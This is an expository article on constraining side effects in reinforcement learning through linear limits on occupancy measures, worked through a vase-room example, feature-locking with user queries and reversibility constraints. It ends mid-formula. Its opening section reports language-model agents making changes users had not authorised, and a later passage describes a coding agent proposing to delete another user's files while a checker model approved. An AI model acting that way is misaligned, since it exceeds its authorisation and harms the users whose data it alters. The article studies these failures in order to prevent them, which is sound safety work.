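# Side-effect and impact limits as constraints on state occupancy

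## Occupancy measures, side effects and the linear program

An occupancy measure describes how much of its time an agent is expected to spend in each state of its environment, and on each action there. Operations researchers have long used it to turn planning under uncertainty into linear programming, the maximisation of a weighted sum under linear equations and inequalities. It matters to AI safety because it offers a precise way to require that an agent do its task without damaging or rearranging unrelated things. If a limit on these side effects is a linear inequality in the occupancy measure, standard methods can find the best behaviour that respects it.

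*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the standard example of a side effect, in which a cleaning robot has to move a box across a room and might knock over a vase. A designer who anticipates this can attach a negative reward to knocking over the vase, but listing every possible disruption may not be feasible, and a reward for moving the box implies indifference to the rest of the room. The specification should be closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The paper leaves open how to formalise a change to the environment.

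A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer did not ask for. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, contrasts a robot that breaks a vase it could have walked around with a cooking robot that breaks eggs for an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect, because the cooking task requires breaking eggs.

Current AI systems also cause side effects in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendar and ticket tools. It counted changes the user had not authorised, such as updating an internal ticket while sending a reply, or sending invitations to outside partners when moving a meeting. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of the second figure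 comes from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and the goal counted as met automatically. On the other 156 tasks, the figure falls to 4.1%. Success rates were still a poor guide to side effects, since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached about 88% but differed by 16 percentage points in how often they made unauthorised changes.

### States, policies and the vase room

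A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution μ(s), and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action only, whatever came before. A reward r(s,a) scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives the reward at step t the weight γ^t, so that later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) sets the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted reward, here with a factor 1−γ in front:

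J(π) = (1−γ) E( Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) )

The weights (1−γ)γ^t add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the rewards. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1.

The running example is a simplified variant of a gridworld in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), where a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal and the desired behaviour is to walk around it. Here the robot begins in a start state at step 0 and has three actions. It can wait, which changes nothing. It can take the short way, which permanently breaks the vase and reaches the goal at step 1. Or it can take the long way, which passes through a corridor state and reaches the goal at step 2 with the vase intact. The goal is absorbing, meaning that the robot never leaves it, and gives a reward of 1 per step. There is no other reward. Because a state has to include whatever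 matters for the future, the goal with the vase intact and the goal with the vase broken are separate states. Together with the start and the corridor, they make four states.

Let γ = 0.9. The short way then has a return of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.9. The long way starts receiving reward one step later and has a return of 0.81. Waiting forever has a return of 0. A robot that maximises return therefore breaks the vase, which gains it 0.09 over the long way.

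### Time spent as a distribution

The occupancy measure of a policy keeps the discount weights and leaves out the reward:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Summing over the actions gives the occupancy of a state, d(s) = Σ_a d(s,a). The entries d(s,a) are non-negative and add up to 1, so d is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. If a run of the policy has probability 1−γ of stopping at each step, it stops at step t with probability (1−γ)γ^t. The probability that it stops while the agent is in state s and taking action a is therefore Σ_t (1−γ)γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), which equals d(s,a). *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) equivalently describes d as the result of marginalising out time with a geometric distribution.

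With γ = 0.9, the clock has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step, so an average run covers ten steps. This average, 1/(1−γ), is often called the effective horizon. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2022) uses it to explain that d describes behaviour from the start up to roughly that point. In the vase room, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. The state occupancy approaches the starting distribution as γ falls towards 0, and the long-run distribution, where one exists, as γ rises towards 1.

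Discounting can represent a real chance that the process will end. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a discounted return equals an undiscounted total when an outside event ends the process with probability 1−γ at every step. Discounting may be a poor model when the chance of ending depends on the state or action, as it would for a robot that is more likely to break down among shards.

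Three policies for the vase room give the following occupancies. Under the third, the robot takes the short way with probability 0.1 and the long way otherwise.

| | Always long | Always short | Short with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Corridor | 0.09 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Goal, vase intact | 0.81 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Goal, vase broken | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Return | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.819 |

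The return in the last row is simply the sum of the two goal rows, because only those states pay. The general version takes one line. With bounded rewards and γ below 1 the infinite sum converges, so one may exchange it with the expectation:

J(π) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s,a) = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r(s,a) = ⟨d,r⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entrywise products. The argument holds for any bounded function of states and actions, not just the reward r. The function's expected discounted sum, multiplied by 1−γ, equals its inner product with d.

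### The flow constraints

Not every distribution over states and actions is the occupancy measure of some policy. No robot can spend all its time at the goal without first leaving the start. To find the exact conditions, separate step 0 from the rest:

d(s) = (1−γ) μ(s) + (1−γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^t P(s_t = s)

The agent is in s at step t only if it was in some state s′ one step earlier, took some action a′ there, and moved to s. So P(s_t = s) is the sum over s′ and a′ of P(s|s′,a′) P(s_{t−1} = s′, a_{t−1} = a′). Put this into the second term, pull out one factor of γ and renumber the steps. What is left inside the sum is d(s′,a′) again:

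Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′), for every state s

These are the flow constraints, one linear equation per state. The occupancy of a state equals what the starting distribution puts there plus the discounted inflow. Adding the equations over all states gives T = (1−γ) + γT for the total T, so T = 1 and we don't need a separate condition to make d a distribution. Some papers omit the factor 1−γ from the definition, including *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026). Occupancies defined this way add up to 1/(1−γ), which would be 10 in the vase room, and any limit on them has to grow by the same factor.

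In the vase room the four equations are:

- d(start) = 0.1 + 0.9 d(start, wait)
- d(corridor) = 0.9 d(start, long)
- d(intact goal) = 0.9 d(corridor) + 0.9 d(intact goal)
- d(broken goal) = 0.9 d(start, short) + 0.9 d(broken goal)

The last one simplifies to d(broken goal) = 9 d(start, short). Suppose the robot never waits and takes the short way with probability p. Then d(start, short) = 0.1p, the occupancy of the broken vase is 0.9p, and the return is 0.9p + 0.81(1−p) = 0.81 + 0.09p.

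The converse also holds, and the whole method rests on it: every non-negative vector that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of a policy. One reads the policy off the vector by asking what share of a state's occupancy goes to each action:

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_{a′} d(s,a′)

Where the denominator is zero, the policy never visits the state, so any choice of action will do there, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. We can check that the recipe works by substituting d(s,a) = π(a|s) d(s) into the flow constraints, which gives a linear system for the state occupancies d(s) alone. For γ below 1, that system has exactly one solution. The true state occupancy of π solves it, so it must equal d(s).

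The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes that memory does not help the agent as long as return and side effects both depend on behaviour only through d. The derivation of the flow constraints does not require a memoryless policy, so the occupancy measure of a policy that uses the entire past satisfies the same equations. Applying the recipe to that measure then yields a memoryless policy with identical occupancies.

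### The linear program and the budget

Finding the best policy now becomes a linear program. Choose the vector d to

maximise ⟨d,r⟩ subject to the flow constraints and d ≥ 0.

There is one unknown for each pair of a state and an action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the change of variables makes the return linear in d. The return is not convex in a policy's parameters, so a search over them can get stuck at a local optimum. The feasible vectors form a convex polytope, a flat-sided body that contains the average of any two of its points. Averaging two occupancy measures corresponds to tossing a coin at the outset to decide which of the two policies to follow. The third column of the table above is a weighted average, with one tenth of the weight on the second column and nine tenths on the first.

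A side-effect limit enters as one more inequality. Let the impact cost c(s,a) be a number that says how much side effect to charge for taking action a in state s, and let the budget ε be the upper limit on the expected charge:

⟨d,c⟩ ≤ ε

This inequality is equivalent to (1−γ) E( Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ) ≤ ε, by the identity for the return with c in place of r. Any limit on an expected discounted sum of per-step costs can be written as a linear inequality in d in the same way. Conversely, any linear inequality in d is such a limit, with its coefficients as the costs. An MDP with one or more such limits is called a constrained MDP. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) describes constrained MDPs as the most common formal model of reinforcement learning under safety or resource limits.

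For the vase, let c equal 1 in the broken goal and 0 everywhere else, and set the budget at 0.09. The limit becomes 0.9p ≤ 0.09, so p can be at most 0.1. Return rises with p, and waiting only postpones the reward, so the optimum is p = 0.1, with a return of 0.819. The linear program's solution is d(start, short) = 0.01 and d(start, long) = 0.09, and dividing each by their sum of 0.1 gives the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. A designer could instead limit the act of breaking, with c = 1 on the short way and 0 elsewhere. Since d(broken goal) is always 9 times d(start, short), a budget of 0.01 on the act allows the same policies as a budget of 0.09 on the broken state.

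Tabas and colleagues show that when the cost is 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, the inner product is the probability of finding the system in a bad state under the occupancy measure. In the vase room, the 0.09 is the chance that the vase lies broken when the random clock stops. This is lower than the one-in-ten chance that the vase breaks in a run, because the clock stops at step 0, before anything can break, with probability 0.1. When costs vary in size, the limit controls only their average, which reveals little about rare, severe outcomes. As one remedy, they propose counting only the amount by which a cost exceeds some threshold. The resulting constraint bounds the expected severity of the worst cases and is still linear in d if the threshold is chosen beforehand.

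The robot breaks vases at random, and such randomisation is typical of constrained MDPs. Always taking the short way from the start state exceeds the budget, while always taking the long way leaves it unused and gives a return of 0.81. Mixing the two uses the budget and raises the return by 0.009. With a single budget, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, because a corner of the polytope has at most one more positive entry than there are visited states. Designers may want to avoid even that, and the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability and explainability as reasons to prefer deterministic policies. It also shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard, which means that no one knows an efficient method for all cases. The proof encodes the problem of finding a route that visits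 every point of a network exactly once and returns to its start. If randomisation is allowed, a linear program can determine whether any policy satisfies the limits.

Budgets also remove a convenient property of ordinary MDPs. Without a budget, one can compute the best action state by state, working backwards from the future, and the result is optimal from every starting point. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, warn that this principle may fail under constraints, so they use the linear program instead. It can fail because all states share one budget. Suppose the vase robot begins in the corridor half the time, already past the vase. The occupancy of the broken vase drops to 0.45p, so the same budget of 0.09 now permits p = 0.2. The robot now breaks the vase twice as often from the original start state, although nothing about that state has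 changed. Tercan and Ozay study this dependence in general and derive bounds on how much the best return can change when the starting distribution changes.

A more basic objection to constraints is that they are too inflexible to serve as a general criterion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) raise it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, though they grant that constraints work well if one knows exactly what the agent must avoid. A rule that the starting state must always remain reachable forbids making an omelette, however large the reward. A budget above zero relaxes the rule but doesn't answer the objection. If broken eggs had the same cost as the broken vase, a cooking robot with the same small budget would make its omelette on only a small share of occasions, and increasing the reward would not raise that share. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to subtract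 a weighted penalty from the reward, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Within the linear program, the remedy is to set the cost of broken eggs to zero, which requires someone to know in advance which side effects are acceptable.

### Which limits have this form

The discounted occupancy measure adds all time steps together, so a limit on what happens at one particular step cannot be expressed directly in terms of it. For tasks of fixed length, Li and colleagues keep a separate occupancy vector for every step of an episode, which makes a cap on the cost at a single step linear, like a cap on the total. The combined vector is larger because time becomes part of the state.

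Other limits are nonlinear in d however one arranges the time steps. Milosevic and Scherf treat constrained MDPs as one case of a wider family in which goals and limits can be nonlinear functions of d. In one of their experiments, on a five-by-five grid, the agent has to behave in varied ways while keeping its occupancy within 0.1 bits of a given policy's, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. No fixed set of weights on states reproduces that limit exactly, because under a linear limit an extra unit of time in a state always adds the same amount, whereas its effect on the divergence depends on how much time the agent already spends there.

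The cost c(s,a) can still depend on the transition probabilities, on how many other states remain reachable from s, or on a comparison with what would have happened had the robot waited. It may take a lot of computation, but it cannot depend on the policy that the linear program will select. For the broken vase, such a cost vector is easy to write down, because the state includes whether the vase is whole and a single entry of 1 is enough. For reversibility, or for impact on the environment as a whole, it is far less obvious that such a vector exists. The question is therefore which side-effect limits can be written as ⟨d,c⟩ ≤ ε, with the cost vector c fixed before anyone chooses the policy.

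## Forbidding changes to listed features

The simplest limit of this form assigns 1 to every state in which something protected has changed, and sets the budget to zero. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) developed it in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* for robots that run errands for a user. They use a factored MDP, in which a state lists the values of separate features, such as the robot's location, the position of a door and the cleanliness of a carpet. The vase room has two features, the robot's location and the condition of the vase.

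The agent sorts the features by what it knows of the user's wishes. A feature is free if the agent knows that it may change it, locked if the agent knows that it must never do so, and unknown if nobody has told it either way. Until it learns otherwise, the agent treats unknown features as locked. It then solves the linear program from the previous section with one addition:

d(s,a) = 0 for every action a in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

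Zhang and colleagues call the solution a safely-optimal policy. In the vase room, if the vase is locked or its status is unknown, the constraint is d(broken goal) = 0, so the robot takes the long way and gets a return of 0.81. If the user says the vase is free to change, the robot breaks it and gets 0.9.

These equations are equivalent to the single inequality ⟨d,c⟩ ≤ 0, where c is 1 in the forbidden states and 0 elsewhere. No entry of d or c is negative, so the inequality holds only if every forbidden state has zero occupancy.

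### Why zero is a special budget

Every step has a positive weight in the occupancy measure, so zero occupancy means that the robot has no chance of entering the forbidden state at any step, whatever the value of γ. If the budget is positive, γ matters. At γ = 0.9, a policy that is certain to break the vase at step 23 satisfies a budget of 0.09, because all the steps from then on have a total weight of 0.9^23, or about 0.089.

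*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds this error for a task of T steps in which the designer tolerates a probability δ of the agent ever being unsafe. With suitably chosen costs, a discounted limit can overshoot the tolerated probability by an amount of order δT(1−γ). The error is zero when δ is zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) separates limits on expected costs from limits that must hold with probability 1, and notes that the second group usually lowers the reward. A limit of zero on non-negative costs belongs to both groups.

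Requiring zero occupancy of forbidden states also makes planning easier. The planner can delete every action that might lead to a forbidden state, then every action that might lead to a state with no actions left, and so on. This leaves an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy that can be computed state by state, so the robot no longer has any reason to break vases at random. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) also separates safety from reward, but for an agent that doesn't know the dangers in advance. The agent learns a "barrier function", which encodes the requirement that damage have probability zero.

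### Accidents, standing still and infeasibility

A zero constraint can rule out every useful policy when actions have random results. Suppose the long way carries a 1% chance of knocking over the vase on the first step. The only policy that satisfies the constraint is to wait forever. For such cases, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) suggests replacing the zeros with upper bounds on the occupancy of unsafe states. The long way needs a bound of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If a cautious designer allows 0.02 to be sure that the task remains possible, the robot will deliberately take the short way in about 1.2% of runs, because the bound limits total breakage, whether accidental or deliberate.

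Waiting forever changes nothing in the room, so it satisfies any set of zero constraints. The 2020 paper therefore adds another linear inequality, which requires the occupancy of the goal states to be at least some minimum δ_G. The minimum needs some care, because discounting lowers the goal occupancy when the robot arrives late. The long way has a goal occupancy of 0.81, so with a locked vase and a minimum of 0.85, the program has no solution, even though the robot could reach the goal in every run. If the minimum is low, the robot can satisfy it while rarely reaching the goal. The paper's experiments use 0.1 expected discounted visits at γ = 0.9, which is 0.01 in normalised terms. In the vase room, a robot could satisfy that by taking the long way in one run out of 81 and waiting in the others, though it would have no reason to do so while the goal gives a reward.

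Once there is a minimum, the program can be infeasible. The robot first tries to solve it with the unknown features treated as locked. If that fails, it tries again with them treated as free. If the second attempt also fails, no answer from the user can help, so the robot stops and reports that it cannot reach the goal safely. If the second attempt succeeds, the robot can ask the user about the unknown features. For example, suppose the corridor is blocked, the condition of the vase is an unknown feature and the minimum is 0.5. The robot can then meet the minimum only if the user does not mind what happens to the vase.

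Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) object in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that an agent that stops in this way is unsuitable where people expect it to finish the task and do as little damage as possible. The objection seems right to me about this formulation, because the program forbids a policy that dirties one locked carpet and one that dirties five equally, and so gives no grounds for preferring the first.

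### Which features are worth asking about

In the 2018 paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Two slower routes each require moving a box and opening an inner door, and an even slower one goes around the boxes and requires only opening the door. The building also has a third box and an outer door. The user has said nothing about any of these objects, and asking about all of them would be tedious.

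A policy is dominating if it is safely optimal for some possible set of answers. Here, the four routes are the dominating policies. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it, so the carpet, the first two boxes and the inner door are relevant. The robot does not need to ask about the third box or the outer door, because no answer would lead it to choose a plan that changes them.

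To find these policies, the robot first solves the program with all unknown features free to change, which gives the route across the carpet. It then locks the carpet and solves again, which adds a box and the inner door to the list. It keeps locking combinations of the features found so far until it finds nothing new. With n relevant features there can be 2^n combinations, but many need no calculation. If the best policy under one set of locks does not change another feature, locking that feature too cannot change the result. In the example, this rule eliminates 11 of the 16 combinations.

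Zhang and colleagues assume in 2018 that the robot already has a safe policy and may interrupt the user once, with a question about k features, to find a better one. Let u(q,C) be the return of the best safe policy after the user has answered question q, if C is the set of unknown features that are really free. The maximum regret of q is the most that the robot could lose by not having asked a different question q′:

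MR(q) = max over q′ and C of [ u(q′,C) − u(q,C) ]

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. If the vase is the only unknown feature in the vase room, a useless question has a maximum regret of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and asking about the vase has a maximum regret of 0. With several unknown features, asking only about those on the best route can be a mistake, since a single refusal rules that route out. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, there are three carpets and the robot asks about two of them. A greedy choice of question has a maximum regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best choice.

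Their main experiment uses a 6×6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets, all of them unknown features. The robot moves north, east or northeast from one corner to a switch in the opposite corner. Carpeted cells have a reward of 0 and the others a random reward between −1 and 0, so the robot generally prefers to walk on carpets. The left column and top row never have carpets, so there is always a safe path. Over 1,500 trials, they compared their algorithm, MMRQ-k, with an exhaustive search, a greedy method and random questions. They rescaled regret so that the best possible question scores 0 and a useless one scores 1.

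MMRQ-k always scored 0, as a theorem in the paper guarantees. The greedy method came close for small k and fell behind as k grew. The gap was largest for questions about four features when all ten were relevant. But every method did well when k approached ten, because there was little left to choose. MMRQ-k took longer than the greedy method but much less time than the exhaustive search, for which the paper plots times only up to k = 3.

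### Asking until a safe policy turns up

The 2020 paper covers the case where a robot starts with no safe policy. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or can prove that none exists, and it tries to keep the expected number of questions low. This method requires the probability that each unknown feature is free.

Suppose there are two routes to the goal. One changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The robot can give up once each route contains a locked feature, which happens if feature 1 is locked or if features 2 and 3 both are. To describe success, the paper borrows the irreducible infeasible set from linear programming. When all other features are free, locking every feature in such a set makes the task impossible, but freeing any one of them makes it possible again. Here the sets are {1} and {2,3}. The robot has a safe policy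 once each set contains a feature it knows is free.

Each answer therefore makes progress towards one of two proofs. A "yes" deals with every infeasible set that contains the feature, and a "no" deals with every route that changes it. The set-cover rule in the paper scores a feature by its expected progress on both:

score = P(free) × share of remaining infeasible sets that contain it + P(locked) × share of remaining routes that change it

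If feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and the other two with probability 0.6, feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the others score 0.5 each. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average. A robot that instead pursues the route most likely to be allowed starts with feature 2 or 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average.

The rule can also pick a poor question. If feature 1 has a 0.9 probability of being free and the others have a 0.1 probability each, the rule still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second rule, which estimates how many questions remain after each possible answer, instead confirms that features 2 and 3 are locked and needs only 2.09.

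Zhang and colleagues tested both rules on 6×6 grids with five walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each carpet count. Both rules came close to the minimum expected number of questions. The second came slightly closer but required a little more computation. Finding the exact optimum with 14 carpets took about 41 seconds per question. On a 10×10 grid with 40 carpets, where computing the exact optimum was infeasible, the second rule again came closest to an oracle given the user's answers in advance.

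The paper takes the probabilities as given. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem in reward learning, where a person's teaching covers some features better than others. The robot uses the teaching data to direct its questions at the poorly taught features and tells the person which features to attend to. In simulation, this targeting beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

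Coding agents now routinely ask for permission before certain actions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes such agents, as well as systems in which a second language model approves or blocks the action in the user's place. In one of its examples, the agent had permission to delete only the current user's files but proposed deleting someone else's, and the second model approved. This kind of checker judges actions as the agent proposes them, whereas the linear program excludes, before the robot moves, every plan that would change a locked feature. The benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) is closer to the locked-feature test because, for tasks on files, it compares the final state with a baseline to detect unauthorised changes. It does not treat the ability to delete a file as evidence of permission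 to do so.

### A door, a cat and a missing vase

Many changes are acceptable if the agent undoes them. The 2018 paper calls a door revertible if the robot may open it but has to restore it by the end of the episode. This is still a zero constraint if the state includes the time, because the program can then forbid states in which the door is open at the last step. Including the time makes the state space larger. There are also new questions to ask, since a door can now be locked, revertible or entirely free. In the paper's experiments, the greedy method chose two questions about the same door, since the answers might allow the robot to leave it open. MMRQ-k chose one question about the door and one about the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step and permission to cross the carpet is worth more than permission to leave the door open.

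Rules that combine features work the same way. The user might allow open inner doors as long as the outer door stays closed, and the program can forbid exactly the states that break this rule. There can be so many of these rules that, in the worst case, the search for dominating policies grows with the size of the state space. Zhang and colleagues suggest simplifying the rules cautiously, for instance by always closing a door that the user might not mind leaving open. A poor simplification makes the robot's questions worse, but the final policy remains safe because the robot still treats everything unconfirmed as locked.

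A rule that applies only to the last step does not cover what happens before it. In one of the paper's examples, a cat escapes through an open door, and closing the door afterwards does not bring it back. Forbidding changes to the cat's location would cover this case, but the location also changes when the cat moves on its own.

Features that can change without the agent are a serious problem for zero constraints. Suppose a cat breaks the vase with probability 0.01 at every step, whatever the robot does. Even if the robot waits forever, the broken vase has an occupancy of 0.083, so the program is infeasible. If the robot could instead shut the cat out before it breaks the vase, only policies that do so would be feasible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent penalised for change will resist natural changes and the actions of other agents, and here the constraint requires it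 to. An upper bound above 0.083 would permit waiting, but a robot that shut the cat out could then use the allowance to break the vase itself.

Zhang and colleagues assume that only the robot changes features, and they leave other cases to future work. A designer can handle simple cases by recording in the state who broke the vase and forbidding changes only to the feature "broken by the robot". This does not settle who is responsible when the robot leaves a door open and a cat gets in and breaks the vase.

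An object that the user forgot to mention is less of a problem if it appears in the state, because the robot treats it as unknown and either leaves it alone or asks. If the state omits the object, the program cannot constrain changes to it. If the vase is removed from the description of the vase room, for example, the two goal states merge into one, and the program sends the robot the short way, with a return of 0.9 and every constraint satisfied. The guarantee covers only the features in the model, and both papers take the model as given. Garriga Alonso (2018), in *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, also notes that the 2018 method does not account for all kinds of side effects, and doubts that the human feedback it needs will scale well.

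Adding more features to the model makes the second problem worse. A detailed enough description includes things that every route changes, such as the dust on the floor or the charge in the battery. Each such feature whose status is unknown is an irreducible infeasible set on its own, so the robot cannot confirm a safe policy until the user has approved changes to all of them. The 2018 paper suggests grouping features that are sure to have the same status, so that one answer about a box can cover all boxes, but someone still has to know which features belong together.

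Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, handle features missing from a robot's model by changing the environment. In their example, a robot pushes a box across a rug and dirties it, because its model contains only what the task needs. The robot shows a person sample runs of its policy. The person estimates the damage and, if it exceeds a tolerance, tries a modification such as moving the rug. The robot then plans again, and the modification is kept only if it reduces the damage and the robot can still do its task nearly as well. The robot never needs to represent the rug, but the person has to notice the damage. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein restrict the method to side effects that are not safety-critical.

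## Reversibility as a constraint on where the agent goes

A designer can limit irreversible behavior by naming a home, such as the robot's starting state, and requiring that the robot remain able to return to it, without listing protected features. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) develops this approach for robots that explore unfamiliar surroundings. In one of its examples, a robot helicopter learning to fly should be able to land whenever the experimenter recalls it, perhaps because it is low on fuel.

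Suppose the recall comes with probability 1−γ at every step. This is the random clock from the first section, so the occupancy d(s) is the probability that the recall finds the robot in state s. Until then the robot follows an outbound policy, which serves its task, and afterwards it switches to a return policy. Let v*(s) be the probability of ever reaching home from s under the best return policy. With known transition probabilities, the outbound policy is δ-safe if

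Σ_s d(s) v*(s) ≥ δ

The left-hand side is the probability that the robot gets home after the recall. The designer chooses the safety level δ.

Moldovan and Abbeel find the best δ-safe policy in two steps. Step one computes v*, which is 1 at home and elsewhere satisfies

v*(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v*(s′)

In a state that the robot can never leave, any number satisfies this equation, so we take the smallest non-negative solution, which is 0 there. Step two solves a constrained MDP, maximising ⟨d,r⟩ subject to the flow constraints and the inequality above. Since the occupancies sum to 1, the inequality is an ordinary budget constraint with impact cost c(s) = 1 − v*(s) and limit ε = 1 − δ.

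The constraint is linear, even though the outbound and return policies are both unknown and their effects multiply, because v* depends on the environment and not on the outbound policy. If the robot is in s when it is recalled, its chance of getting home doesn't depend on how it got there. One return policy is also best from every state at once, and no entry of d is negative, so that policy is best whatever the outbound policy is. The planner can therefore compute v* first and then treat it as a fixed list of numbers.

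### A vase that can be repaired

In the vase room, home cannot be the start state, because the goal is absorbing and a robot that reaches it by either route never gets back to the start. With δ = 0.91, the best attainable return would be 0.09. The robot would spend most of its time waiting. When it did leave, it would take the short way, because reaching the goal already rules out getting back to the start, whether or not the vase breaks.

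So let home be the set of all states in which the vase is intact. If nobody can repair the vase, v* is 0 in the broken goal and 1 everywhere else. With p again the probability of taking the short way, the constraint becomes 1 − 0.9p ≥ 0.91, so p can be at most 0.1. A budget of 0.09 on the broken vase gives the same limit.

Now suppose the robot can attempt one repair, which succeeds half the time. The broken goal then has v* = 0.5, and the constraint becomes 1 − 0.45p ≥ 0.91. The limit on p doubles to 0.2, and the return rises from 0.819 to 0.828.

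The constraint gives the robot no reason to attempt the repair before a recall. An attempt leaves the vase either intact or beyond repair, so the average chance of return stays at 0.5. If the repair were certain to work, v* would be 1 everywhere and the constraint would have no effect. The robot would break the vase in every run, earn its return of 0.9 and leave the pieces on the floor. The same would happen if each attempt worked half the time but the robot could keep trying without limit, because an attempt would eventually succeed.

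A designer can give slower returns less weight. Krakovna and colleagues define a discounted version of reachability, in which a return that takes n steps counts as γ_r^n. With γ_r = 0.9 and unlimited attempts at repair, the broken goal has a value of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and p can be at most 0.55. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a related option, requiring that the robot be able to return within a fixed number of steps. Both versions still concern the robot's ability to return.

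With an ordinary budget on the broken state, by contrast, the robot uses less of the budget if it actually repairs the vase. If a repair takes one step and always works, a robot that breaks the vase and repairs it at once leaves it broken only at step 1, which has a weight of 0.09. It can do this in every run and stay within a budget of 0.09. The reversibility constraint suits the helicopter better than the household robot, because the helicopter is actually recalled and runs its return policy, while a household robot may never be recalled.

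### When the way back is uncertain

A robot on new terrain does not know the transition probabilities. Moldovan and Abbeel give it a belief β, a probability distribution over possible MDPs, and average the chance of return over this belief as well. The robot must choose one return policy without knowing which MDP it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel also give a counterexample to each of three simpler definitions of safety.

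A list of safe states and actions is enough only at δ = 1, where the robot must avoid every state where v* is below 1. At lower values of δ, whether an action is safe can depend on the rest of the policy. In the paper's counterexample, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other repeats a third action until it falls into a trap it cannot leave. Similarly, in the vase room without repair, a policy that takes the short way one time in ten is safe at 0.91, while a policy that always takes it is safe at only 0.1. No list of permitted actions allows the first policy and excludes the second, but a linear constraint can, because it accounts for how often the robot takes each action.

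Another definition would require only that a policy for returning home exist in each possible MDP. Suppose the robot considers two MDPs equally likely, and the route home from state B goes through U in one and through L in the other. A return policy exists in each, but the robot does not know which one to follow.

Another option is to plan in the average of the possible MDPs, but this can overestimate the chance of repair. Suppose the robot has a glue that either always works on this vase or never does, with probability 0.5 each. In the averaged MDP, every attempt works half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually, and p has no limit. The true chance of repair is 0.5, because if the first attempt fails, later ones will too.

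The correct definition is hard to compute, since Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof encodes 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. To get home, the robot has to pass through one state for each clause, and it can leave that state only if one of the clause's alternatives is true. The robot believes that all assignments of true and false to the variables are equally likely. This belief takes only a line to write down, but it covers exponentially many MDPs. Under it, the robot has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment satisfies every clause.

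They avoid this difficulty with a stricter constraint that is easy to compute. It uses the averaged transition probabilities P̄ and charges the robot for its uncertainty:

σ(s,a) = Σ_{s′} E_β[ min(0, P(s′|s,a) − P̄(s′|s,a)) ]

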